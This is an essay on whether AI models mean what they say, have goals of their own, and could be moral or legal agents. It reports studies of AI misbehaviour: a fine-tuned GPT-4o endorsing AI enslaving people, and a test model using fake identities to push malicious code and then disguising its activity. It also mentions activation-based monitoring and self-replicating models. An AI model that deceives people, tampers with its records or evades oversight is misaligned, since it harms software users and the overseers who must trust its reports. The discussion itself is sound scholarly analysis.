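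The network therefore has internal states that track the board and guide its output. Training could favour these states because they track the board. If so, a state that puts a disc on the wrong square would be mistaken, just as a written record of a chess game can be mistaken.

It is less clear what these states are about. The network has had no contact with wooden discs, and its states would fit a game played with coloured lights just as well. This hardly matters for Othello, since the game is the same whether people play it with discs or lights. It matters more for "coconut", because something could occupy the same place in a pattern of relations without being a coconut.

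Studies of ordinary words have also found some matching structure. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of words such as "left" and "north" in a small grid made of text characters. The model then correctly used related words that were not in the examples, even when the researchers rotated the grid. It failed when they scrambled the links between words and directions, which suggests that it relied on how the directions relate to one another.

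However, accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate internal map. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly until the researchers introduced unusual detours. The street map implied by the models' predictions contained impossible streets and flyovers. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, "Broadway" could still refer to Broadway in such a model's output, just as Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano. Evidence about what a word refers to doesn't settle how accurate the representation behind it is, or vice versa.

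### Rhymes, sums and injected thoughts

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how groups of activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku affected one another. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, activations for possible rhyme words appeared at the end of the first line, before it began the second. The researchers could suppress the planned word or insert another, and the second line changed to fit. This shows that a model can represent a word such as "rabbit" well before producing it, but not whether anything in the model is about rabbits.

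They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation matched what people write about addition rather than the model's own computation, so a model's account of itself is poor evidence by default.

Later in 2025 Lindsey tested such reports directly. He recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with very few false alarms. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) summarises the result as a limited and highly unreliable form of introspective awareness.

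Even so, in this experiment at least, the model's words are connected to something other than more words. The experimenter knows which concept was inserted into the model, so a report can be true or false, and the successful reports depended on the state they described. The result leaves open how the model detects the change and whether it experiences anything.

Fenoglio argues that no experiment of this kind could show that a model means what it says. In his view, a sentence counts as a claim only within a practice where others can challenge the speaker and hold them responsible, and at present only people have that standing. He leaves open whether future institutions could give it to machines. His requirement is plausible for promises and assertions but too demanding for all meaning, since a vervet monkey's alarm call can be false although nobody will ask the monkey to justify it.

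In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. If a translation helps people predict what a model will do, the activity must carry the relevant information. But the translator chooses the words, and two translations might predict equally well yet describe the activity as being about different things, as Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella did. Changing the activity, as in the Othello experiment, can rule out some translations, but perhaps not enough to leave only one.

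### Is the next token an interpretant?

*The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen, 2025) applies Peirce's scheme to a conversation with a chatbot. The prompt is the sign. Its object is what the user has in mind and the part of the world the user wants to know about. The interpretant is the model's processing of the prompt, which ends in a response. The response then becomes a new sign for the user, who interprets it and may write a better prompt. Thellefsen and colleagues say the model interprets by matching statistical patterns, without conscious understanding.

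In *Not Minds, but Signs*, Picca (2025) argues that humans supply the interpretant. A model rearranges and circulates signs, he says, but has no access to their objects, so its output acquires meaning only when somebody reads it. He compares the output to Luciano Berio's *Sequenza I*, a piece of music that is not finished until someone plays it. The score limits what the performer can play but leaves many decisions open.

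Both descriptions fit a single exchange, partly because "interpretant" means something different in each. For Peirce, an interpretant is an effect that a sign has because it stands for something, so the next token qualifies only if the model is responding to what the earlier tokens stand for and not only to their wording. Othello offers a way to test this, since different lists of moves can lead to the same position. A network that continued both lists in the same way, because both had produced the same internal board, would be responding to the position. The internal board would then be a better candidate for the interpretant than the next token, which is only one result of it.

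The same test could help decide between Picca and Thellefsen and colleagues. Researchers could give a software-repair agent two error messages that describe the same fault in different words, and two that describe different faults in almost the same words. If its repairs depended on the wording, that would support Picca. If they depended on the fault, and changing the internal state that tracked the fault also changed the repair, that would support Thellefsen and colleagues. Picca's account already seems less natural for such an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent can go from error message to repair many times before anyone reads any of the text. He could reply that people wrote the tests and decided what the program is for.

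Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, who treats natural processes as forms of computation, sees less of a gap between organisms and machines. She describes cognition as a kind of information processing that begins with single cells and includes using signs. An artificial system could in principle do the same if its processing were organised in the right way. Her account would gain support if a single measure of that organisation predicted which cells and programs correct their own misreadings. If cells and programs with the same score still behaved differently, the measure would be missing something that depends on being alive.

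Winfried Nöth is more cautious in *Semiotic Machines* (2002). He uses Peirce's idea of a quasi-sign, which resembles a sign in only some respects. Peirce remarked that when a thermometer is connected to a heater so that it controls the temperature, people call this automatic regulation and not the action of a sign. A language model does much more processing between input and output than a thermostat, but for Nöth genuine semiosis also requires a system to control its own interpretations in pursuit of a purpose. His view would gain support if every correction an agent made served only standards set by its makers or users. An agent that came to reject one of those standards to pursue a goal nobody had given it would be evidence that a machine can interpret signs in the full sense.

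## Do AI agents have goals of their own?

A software-repair agent behaves as if it had a goal. To ask whether the goal is its own, we need to know what the agent is. Several things involved in every repair might be the agent, including the trained network, the computers that run it, one particular conversation, the character the network plays, and the network together with its harness.

### Which thing would have the goal?

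*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the philosopher David Chalmers's three reasons for doubting that an AI agent's goals belong to the trained network. He argues that the network is an abstract function, that it does not change during a conversation, and that its behavior varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. For example, the same network may repair a program for one person and play the villain in another person's story.

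In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls the things we talk to "quasi-agents". They have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning we can interpret their behaviour as showing beliefs and desires, whether or not they really have any. The hardware is a poor candidate for the thing we talk to, because a company may run one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and another in California, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. Another candidate is the network as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. But companies sometimes switch a conversation to a different network partway through, so Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a series of such runs in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

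Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts from one step to the next. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the steps, and that this is too little to sustain a mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also passes on the results of earlier computation. Each layer stores lists of numbers for every token, and later steps can use them. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the step after the hundredth token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

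These links are much richer than a transcript, but Birch could answer that they add nothing to the two connections he already allows, because the software can delete the stored numbers and recalculate them from the transcript and the weights. A goal can persist through weaker links than a mind may need. A company's plan can survive in its files while the staff change, and a repair agent's notes can carry its task from one network to another.

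It is harder to say whether the characters that language models play have goals. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described the models as playing roles. If that is all they do, a villain's plan to rob a bank is no more the network's goal than Macbeth's ambition is the actor's. Birch regards the characters as illusions in the user's mind, while Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the characters could have minds. Beckmann and Butlin think the role-play picture underrates characters, because companies now train a network to play one helpful assistant by default. Researchers have also found directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits, so something inside the network can make the same character recur across conversations.

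The repair agent's goals may therefore belong to more than one candidate. The goal of fixing this particular fault belongs most naturally to the network with its harness, which stores the instruction and the notes. A tendency to cut corners belongs to the character, since it would show up in other conversations.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT does not meet two of the three enactive conditions for agency (individuality and normativity) and only partly meets the third (interactional asymmetry).

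On individuality, they argue that a living thing produces and maintains itself, whereas people build and maintain a language model, and nothing the model writes affects whether it continues to exist. They also find it hard to say where the system is, because the network is a set of operations that transforms whatever text arrives, and the hardware could just as well run other programs.

ChatGPT has no norm comparable to a bacterium's need for food, and its makers supplied the error measure used to train it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it often repeats a mistake until somebody points it out, although it can usually find the mistake when asked.

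Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about asymmetry. A prompt sets the model going, and each output follows from the text so far. But each output also becomes part of the next input, so the model influences what it does next. Memory, planning and tools increase this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model with such aids to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs.

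Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" because it lets people converse with an enormous body of writing, and they don't conclude that it is a trivial device. The purposes of the people who wrote the text have left a structure in it, which the model reproduces without having purposes. Floridi described such systems as agency without intelligence, while Barandiaran and Almendros describe them as collective intelligence without agency. They also describe how the library can blend with a user's own intentions. When software completes a sentence in the user's style and the user accepts it as what they meant, part of the intention has formed outside the user.

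### Agents that keep going

Some of the paper's remarks about performance are out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros reported that language models did far worse than people on tests of agents, and warned that errors accumulate when nobody supervises them. The warning is mathematically sound. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.98^50). But if it catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, 99.8% of its steps end up right and it completes about 90% of such jobs. Agents now manage long projects. Hintze (2026) reports in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a coding agent wrote all the code for a scientific study and ran every experiment, while Hintze prompted it, reviewed the code and checked the results.

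Barandiaran and Almendros left open whether language models could at least operate *as if* they were agents, and this answers that question. It does not show that the models meet the enactive conditions for agency, each of which needs to be re-examined.

The verdict on asymmetry now seems too harsh. A harness can start an agent every morning, let it choose the next task from its notes and keep it running for days on one instruction. The agent can also install a tool that changes what its later steps can do, which is modulation in the enactive sense. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) set a threshold for agency that fits this case. An agent's actions and goals must depend on an accessible history, a repertoire that can adapt and an environment, and must change all three in turn. They judged that the models of the time did not meet this threshold,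 but suggested that a combination of memory and tools might make it possible.

A program-repair agent detects a failed test and tries again without a user prompting it, so one premise of the argument about norms is wrong. The argument still holds because the test is someone else's standard, and nothing happens to the agent if the program never works.

Individuality is less clear than it was. What the agent does during a task changes its notes but not its weights. Each call to the network depends on the notes and adds to them, and the notes would have no effect without further calls. This resembles the habit of running, which enactivists accept as a self-maintaining pattern. The resemblance lasts only until the task ends, because a repair agent that succeeds writes its final answer and stops, whereas a bacterium that succeeds goes on living. A harder case would be an agent with a permanent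 job, such as running a website whose income pays for the agent's computing.

In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that the architecture of current AI is "too flat" for agency, however large the models become, because it cannot have the circular organisation across levels that organisms have. He would drop the term "AI agent". Gardner and Baulin similarly distinguish "agentic" systems, which give an impression of agency, from "agential" ones, which produce and maintain themselves and at present are probably all organisms.

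"Mimicry" is a misleading word for what AI agents do, because an agent that repairs software produces software that works, whereas an actor playing a surgeon heals nobody. Jaeger's underlying claim is about organisation, and supporting it requires an argument that only the organisation of living things can give rise to goals.

### Goals from reinforcement learning

Butlin (2022) gives a rival account of where goals come from in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. He starts from Dretske's idea that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an inner state because of what that state indicates. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when it sees one. The idea also covers AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that learned to label photographs. Its "panda" state produces the label "panda" because that state occurred with pictures of pandas in training. But Butlin thinks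 it is wrong to say that AlexNet pursues anything.

He argues that AlexNet is not sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value of a step for what it makes possible later. The label AlexNet gives one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an output changes the situation the system faces next, and the system learns to do well over a whole episode.

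Suppose a program plays a game in which it can take either a coin, which is worth 1 point and ends the round, or a key, which is worth nothing but opens a chest worth 10. A common method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward each action will lead to. After each action it compares the estimate with what happened:

error = R + γQ(next action) − Q(this action)

R is the immediate reward, and γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. All the estimates start at 0, and the program corrects each one by half the error.

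1. The program happens to take the key and open the chest. The error for opening the chest is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so that estimate rises to 5.
2. In a later round it takes the key again. The error for taking the key is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25.
3. The estimate for the coin can never rise above 1, so the program now prefers the key.

The program takes the key because of what the key leads to, although taking it earns no reward. Butlin counts a system as an agent if it learned to select its outputs through a process sensitive to what those outputs lead to. On this view, the system remains an agent after training stops, because its learning history still explains what it does. Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that a policy is not an agent once it has stopped learning.

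A model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent on this account, because its predictions in training don't affect the text it receives next. A model trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks does qualify. For example, an agent that repairs programs and is rewarded only when the program works can learn to open a file now because it will need the contents later. A chatbot trained on single replies is a borderline case. It qualifies if we count each token as an output, since every token changes what the model receives next, but not if we count the whole reply as one output, since nothing follows for the reply to influence.

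Butlin's account also implies that a network that only learns to copy an agent's choices is not an agent, even if it behaves identically. Developers often train models this way. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how a large model can write a vast number of worked solutions for a smaller model to imitate. The large model might then have goals while the smaller one has none. Butlin accepts this, as he accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first, but it is hard to believe if the smaller model gets around new obstacles as well as the large one does.

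Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes systems along five dimensions instead of seeking a single test for agency. Dung assesses goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy in a language model without tools. The other entries below are this report's, based on Dung's definitions.

| Dimension | What it takes | Language model alone | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Assuming a goal helps us predict it | Minimal: its goal is to predict text | Yes: its goal is a working program |
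| Autonomy | It gets going by itself and relies on what it learns | None: it waits for a prompt | Some: it works for long periods on one instruction |
| Efficacy | It changes the world without a person in between | None: it only gives people text | Some: it changes files, often under supervision |
| Planning | It has learned to value steps for what they lead to | None from text prediction alone | Yes, if it trained on long tasks |
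| Intentionality | It has beliefs and can reflect on them as reasons | Doubtful | Unclear |

A bacterium pursues food without anyone's help but makes no plans, so it scores higher than the repair agent on autonomy and lower on planning. Dung sees no need to say which of them is more of an agent. This is a sensible way to compare systems, though some of the scores are easy to raise. With a line of code that restarted it every hour, the repair agent would no longer have to wait for prompts, but hardly anyone would say that the line gave it goals of its own.

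### What tests of goals have found

In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. The models had to gather information about simulated blocks, make a plan and carry it out. The researchers tested these skills separately to estimate how well each model could do on the whole task, then compared that estimate with its actual performance. For example, if acting at random would score 10 and a model has the skills to score 90 but scores 58, it has used (58 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 60% of its ability.

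Most models did not make full use of their abilities. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. Those models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. The method is still useful because it distinguishes a system that can't reach a goal from one that doesn't fully pursue it, which Dennett's test of predictability does not do by itself.

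Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, also in 2025, tested whether models have consistent preferences. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes from a long list, varying their order. A model that chose at random among three outcomes would have circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models had them less than 1% of the time. The researchers could also predict the preferences from the models' activations.

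By this measure, large models come close to what Okasha calls rational agency. However, the format required a choice even where a model might have had no preference, and a model imitating a consistent person would also answer consistently. A model's questionnaire answers may also differ from what it does when it has tools and a task.

In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that a model sometimes reasons unprompted about how its behaviour in training will shape later models. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs change its weights, so Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that a model's activity doesn't affect the model is too simple for that kind of training.

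### Whose goals?

A system can pursue a goal consistently without the goal being its own. A stockbroker who always carries out a client's orders will show consistent preferences, but they are the client's. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model so that its preferences moved towards those of a simulated assembly of citizens. The model's preferences were the product of other people's methods both before and after the retraining.

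In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025), Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that when a machine appears to act, the agency comes from its makers. They ask whether the machine or its maker would judge if an AI's action had succeeded. Their account fits a thermostat well, but training can produce goals that no maker wanted. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained the model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selection of questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave people. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a class. Beckmann and Butlin take such results as evidence that the training moves the model into a different character.

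Nobody gave the model those aims, so they can't come from a person's intentions the way a missile's target does. But that alone doesn't make them the model's own. A jammed thermostat can overheat a room against its owner's wishes without wanting the room to be hot.

A goal that came from outside, as the sheepdog's urge to herd did, can also be an agent's own. Unlike the repair agent, though, the dog has something at stake. Herding can exhaust or injure it, and hunger can lead it to stop.

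Dung looks for a different kind of ownership, the ability to consider one's reasons and accept or reject them. A code-repair agent may write that it should not delete a failing test because this would only hide the fault. That statement is weak evidence, since models sometimes misdescribe how they reached an answer. Researchers could get stronger evidence by altering the internal state that tracks the reason. If the agent then deleted the test but otherwise worked as before, the reason had been guiding it. This ability and a stake could occur separately, for example in a machine with only the ability or a dog with only the stake.

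### Machines that feed, repair and copy themselves

Some engineers have tried to build machines that regulate their own condition. In 2000 Di Paolo evolved simulated robots that approached lights. Whenever the activity of a cell in a robot's neural network left a certain range, the connections to that cell began to change. Selection favoured robots that reached the lights and kept their cells within range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which made the robots turn away from the light. Their cells left the range, the connections changed, and in time robots approached the light again, although their sensors had never been swapped during evolution.

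Such a robot passes Kenton and colleagues' test, because it changed its behaviour when its actions began to have different effects. On the enactive account it still has no stake, because it would not have broken down if its cells had stayed out of range. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that could be damaged, so that monitoring their own condition would matter to their survival.

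Other machines gather energy or material. Around 2010, researchers in Bristol built EcoBot-III, a robot that took in food, ran on electricity that bacteria produced from it and expelled the waste. But it relied on the bacteria for digestion and couldn't replace its own parts. In 2025, Philippe Wyder and colleagues reported robots made of magnetic bars that grow by attaching more bars, although people had to make the bars. One robot moved downhill about two-thirds faster by using an extra bar as a walking stick.

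In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) argues that a machine able to find its own energy and produce its own replacements would be an agent in the biological sense even if, like bacteria, it had very little intelligence. Nobody has built such a machine. Hossaini wants engineering standards to stop machines from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings.

Hintze tests reproduction, using small language models and a sandbox called "the box":

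1. The box gives a model the phrase "Let there be life!" and the model produces a string of text, its genome.
2. The box runs the genome as a program, which builds a new model and trains it to reproduce that same genome.
3. The box gives the new model the phrase, and the cycle repeats.

The first genome was a 1,791-byte program that built a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze sampled 20 offspring genomes from the model in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. All the others failed, because almost any change breaks the program. Hintze then added comments, which the program ignores. One offspring had "evs." where its parent had "ever", but it still worked, and all 20 of its own offspring inherited the change. In later experiments selection improved the replicators. A larger model, with 0.6 billion weights, copied its genome to a child almost exactly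 but passed on only part of its knowledge, and the process took days of computing. Copying the file of weights would take far less computing, but it would produce no errors and so no variation for selection to act on.

Critics could say that these models don't sustain themselves, because they depend on machines and code they didn't make. Hintze replies that no organism builds itself from nothing, and that viruses rely on their hosts for almost everything. This is a fair defence of calling the models replicators, but it doesn't make them agents, since Soto and Sonnenschein use the virus as an example of something that reproduces without agency. Hintze's models are likewise inert until the box runs them. Parts of their genomes may still have selected functions, if those parts spread because they improved copying.

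Barandiaran and colleagues would have to call a machine that combined all these abilities an agent if its processes depended on one another in the right way, and Barandiaran and Almendros explicitly leave room for digital agency. Soto and Sonnenschein would still not call it an agent, because they tie agency to the materials of living things and to descent from earlier organisms. But the descent requirement would also exclude the first cells, which did not descend from organisms. And unless someone can explain what living material contributes beyond self-maintenance, the material requirement excludes machines without justification.

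One could also conclude that the enactive test is wrong, because by that test a solar-powered lawnmower that made its own spare parts would have goals of its own, while an agent that runs a whole scientific study would have none. To find out whether self-maintenance matters this much, researchers could put the mower's upkeep in conflict with its mowing, in situations its builders had not foreseen, and do the same with an ordinary robot instructed to stay in working order. If only the mower found new sources of energy or gave up mowing to save itself, its stake in its own survival would help explain its behaviour. If the two behaved alike, self-maintenance would not help explain their behaviour, though it might still matter to whether anything can be good or bad for the machine.

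## Moral and legal agency

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not yet released. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts how the model looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to trick one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, the model altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

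Dennett would say that the model was trying to get the code approved, because assuming that goal is the best way to predict what it did. Searle would say that the model had no intentions, although nobody had asked for the deception either. Enactivists would deny that it was an agent, because it had nothing at stake. Kenton and colleagues would treat the model and the process that trained it as a single agent, which makes the developer part of that agent.

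All of them could still make a company pay for any damage. The choice between them matters more for whether the system itself could be among those who answer for the harm. To decide that, we need to separate agency and moral status from two further things:

- A **moral agent** is an agent that can judge what is right and wrong, and can deserve praise or blame.
- A **legal person** can hold rights and duties in law.

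A dog is an agent with moral status, but it can't deserve blame. A newborn baby is a legal person but not a moral agent. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood from legal agency, which is the ability to change rights and duties through one's actions. An adult who signs a contract has both, while the baby has only legal personhood.

### A launch that no director wanted

Companies are the obvious precedent for holding something other than a human being responsible. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can have intentions of its own because it has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and rules for making decisions. This structure turns what many people intend and do into a single company decision.

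List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, cites mathematical results that support this view. They show that a group's position on an issue may have to differ from its members' positions on that issue if the group is to be consistent. Suppose a company launches a product whenever a majority of its three directors accepts each of three conditions:

| | Is it safe? | Is it legal? | Will it make money? | Should we launch? |
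|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every condition has a majority of two to one, so the company launches a product that all three directors think it shouldn't launch.

Manuel Velasquez replied to French that actions always begin with a company's members, and that the company only carries out and shapes what they intend. He later added that members have real intentions because they have conscious minds, whereas a company has only as-if intentions, in Searle's sense. We may attribute intentions to a company by analogy with people, or because the law treats it as if it had them.

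Velasquez could say that the three directors launched the product, since they cast the votes and kept the rule. That is a good reason to blame them for keeping a bad rule, but it doesn't identify anyone who wanted the launch, and we can't explain the launch without mentioning the rule. Whether the company *intended* the launch depends on whether intentions require a conscious mind, which Searle and Dennett also dispute.

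List sides with French. He defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that motivate it towards how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. Economists explain what firms do by crediting them with goals, and List argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without assuming it has a property, we have a provisional reason to think it really has it. Dennett thinks agency consists in being predictable in this way, but List treats such predictability only as evidence that the three conditions hold.

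List applies the same definition to AI, and describes group agents as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics. A software-repair agent seems to qualify, since it tracks the fault, works towards a program that passes its tests and changes files accordingly. But the definition doesn't explain what makes a state represent something or what makes a goal the system's own, so Searle and the enactivists could accept it and still deny that the repair agent meets it.

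### Harm without enough blame

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. List thinks AI will produce such gaps too, because a system could do something we would blame a person for even if its developers, owners, operators and regulators had all taken proper care.

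A responsibility gap doesn't show that the system is to blame. List points out that a hurricane can do enormous damage for which nobody is responsible, and this doesn't make the hurricane responsible. He argues that something can be held responsible only if it can make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them appropriately, has the information it needs to make those judgements, and controls what it does. A company can meet these conditions if, for example, it has an ethics committee whose judgements affect its decisions.

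When List wrote, AI systems were far from meeting the first condition. Language models can now discuss the ethics of an action, so the harder question is whether such judgements guide what they do. The cover-up in the Mythos 5 test suggests that something in the model tracked what people would object to, but it can't show whether the model was able to respond appropriately and didn't, like a dishonest person, or lacked that ability.

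List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or somebody who legally represents it, is fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability to a group fills the responsibility gap only if holding that group responsible is separately justified.

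List would accept strict liability where an AI system cannot realistically bear responsibility. Under strict liability, owners or operators pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong, as food producers already must. This compensates the victim without anyone having to decide whether the system acted. It leaves some blame unassigned, but that seems a smaller problem than making the victim pay for the harm.

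### Good and evil without a mind

Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, hold that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. As in their three criteria for agency, they start from the features an observer records, and they then set a threshold on those features. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose we record only how many files a repair agent deletes without permission, and set the threshold at zero. The agent is then good until it first deletes a file without permission, and evil afterwards.

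The definition lets us identify the source of a harm, and correct or remove it, before we settle whether the source has a mind, though calling a program evil because of one file sounds absurd. Floridi and Sanders call the source of a good or evil action *accountable* for it, and reserve *responsible* for agents that also have the right intentional states.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that a program's status as a moral agent depends on the observer. A program may seem to its user to act by itself, while its designer sees a fixed table of instructions. The paper argues that if the program can't modify that table, it isn't a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility.

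The philosopher Carissa Véliz rejects the whole idea of morality without a mind. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing. Suppose someone asks such a creature to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The creature moves, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, because it has no idea what pain is. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

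1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for moral reasons, one has to value things such as other people's freedom from pain.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
4. Therefore only such a being can be a moral agent.

List would reject the third step. He allows that a company or an AI system could be a moral agent without experiencing anything, provided it makes moral judgements and acts on them. Véliz answers that a system without feelings has only a list of "values" with numbers attached, and that such a list will fail in situations its makers didn't foresee. This is a prediction about behaviour, and it could be wrong. If a system without feelings handled new moral problems as well as thoughtful people do, Véliz would have to say it still lacked something that made no difference to its decisions.

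Véliz also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy. Their case is good evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. But psychopaths can feel pleasure and pain, so their case doesn't show that this capacity is the missing requirement.

Her practical argument is more persuasive. She thinks that punishing a machine would be only for show, and that blaming it would let the people who designed and used it escape responsibility. A company can't suffer either, but a fine still affects it because its owners and managers mind losing money. A fine would have no effect on an AI system with no assets and no owner. List also worries that people will use algorithms to avoid responsibility, but he points out that treating a company as a legal person doesn't excuse its directors.

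### Legal agency without moral agency

Fourie thinks that the debate about AI has concentrated too much on moral agency, which sets a very high standard. Law, in the tradition of Kant, concerns how people's outward choices fit together, whereas morality also concerns their motives. Something could therefore be a legal agent without being a moral one. Fourie distinguishes kinds of agency by whether they are moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, and judges how widely people accept each of the eight combinations:

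| Who or what acts | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| An adult human being | Conventional | Conventional |
| A human group, such as a nation | Contested | Contested |
| A non-human collective, such as a company | Contested | Conventional |
| An individual non-human, such as an animal or an AI system | Controversial | Controversial |

A company can be a legal agent even if it is not a moral one. Companies own property, make contracts and appear in court under their own names, although philosophers still argue about whether a company can deserve blame. Fourie suggests that a sufficiently capable AI system might likewise become a legal agent, while its developers and owners would remain responsible too. Lawmakers would then have to decide what duties the system could have and what would happen if it broke them. Fourie admits that this would be difficult, because the reason for giving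 such systems legal status is that people struggle to detect and control what they do.

In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which could then be liable for the damage they caused. Critics replied that manufacturers were trying to avoid responsibility for their machines. List would judge such proposals by whether they serve beings that matter for their own sake. A university has the right to own buildings because this helps it teach, not because anyone owes the university itself moral concern. An AI system could have rights of this kind without having moral status.

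List holds that moral status requires consciousness, or at least the potential for it. If an AI system were conscious, people might owe it concern even if it could not be held responsible for anything, as they do with a baby. Véliz, by contrast, holds that a machine that could deserve blame could also suffer, so anyone who built a moral agent would also be creating something that others could harm.

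A legal status also needs a holder, which for an AI agent might be the network, one conversation or the whole system with its harness. AI Frontiers proposes registered identities that would link an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company. It cites a 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the agents could eventually be traced to OpenAI. Such a register can define a unit for legal purposes, much as registering a company's name does, without requiring the agent to be a legal person.

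### Grading systems instead of defining agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid a single line between agents and other things. They grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on four scales and do not require human-like mental states. *Autonomy* is how far a system works without outside direction, and *efficacy* is how much it can change its surroundings. *Goal complexity* covers how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can do. They give these examples:

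| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A law can use such grades without deciding what an agent is. For example, it could require occasional reviews of a system with autonomy 1, and constant monitoring and a way to override a system with autonomy 4. Dennett, Searle and an enactivist could all agree that a car needs more supervision when it has no driver, even if they disagree about whether the car is an agent.

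The grades still depend on contestable choices. For efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the size of a system's impact with the kind of place it works in. If we number impact from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive) and environments as 1 (simulated), 2 (mediated by people) and 3 (physical), their grades follow the rule

efficacy = impact + environment − 1

Systems that can only observe get a grade of 0. Complete control of a simulation gets a 3, the same as a slight effect on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grades a rough guide that needs refining. The grades don't cover, for example, an agent that deletes a hospital's records, because it doesn't act in a simulation, through human intermediaries or on physical objects.

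The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous, so a law that uses it would have to specify which sense applies. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), many writers follow Russell and Norvig, for whom a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. A factory robot that repeats a fixed routine for a year without supervision would have little autonomy in that sense, but a lot if autonomy means working without oversight.

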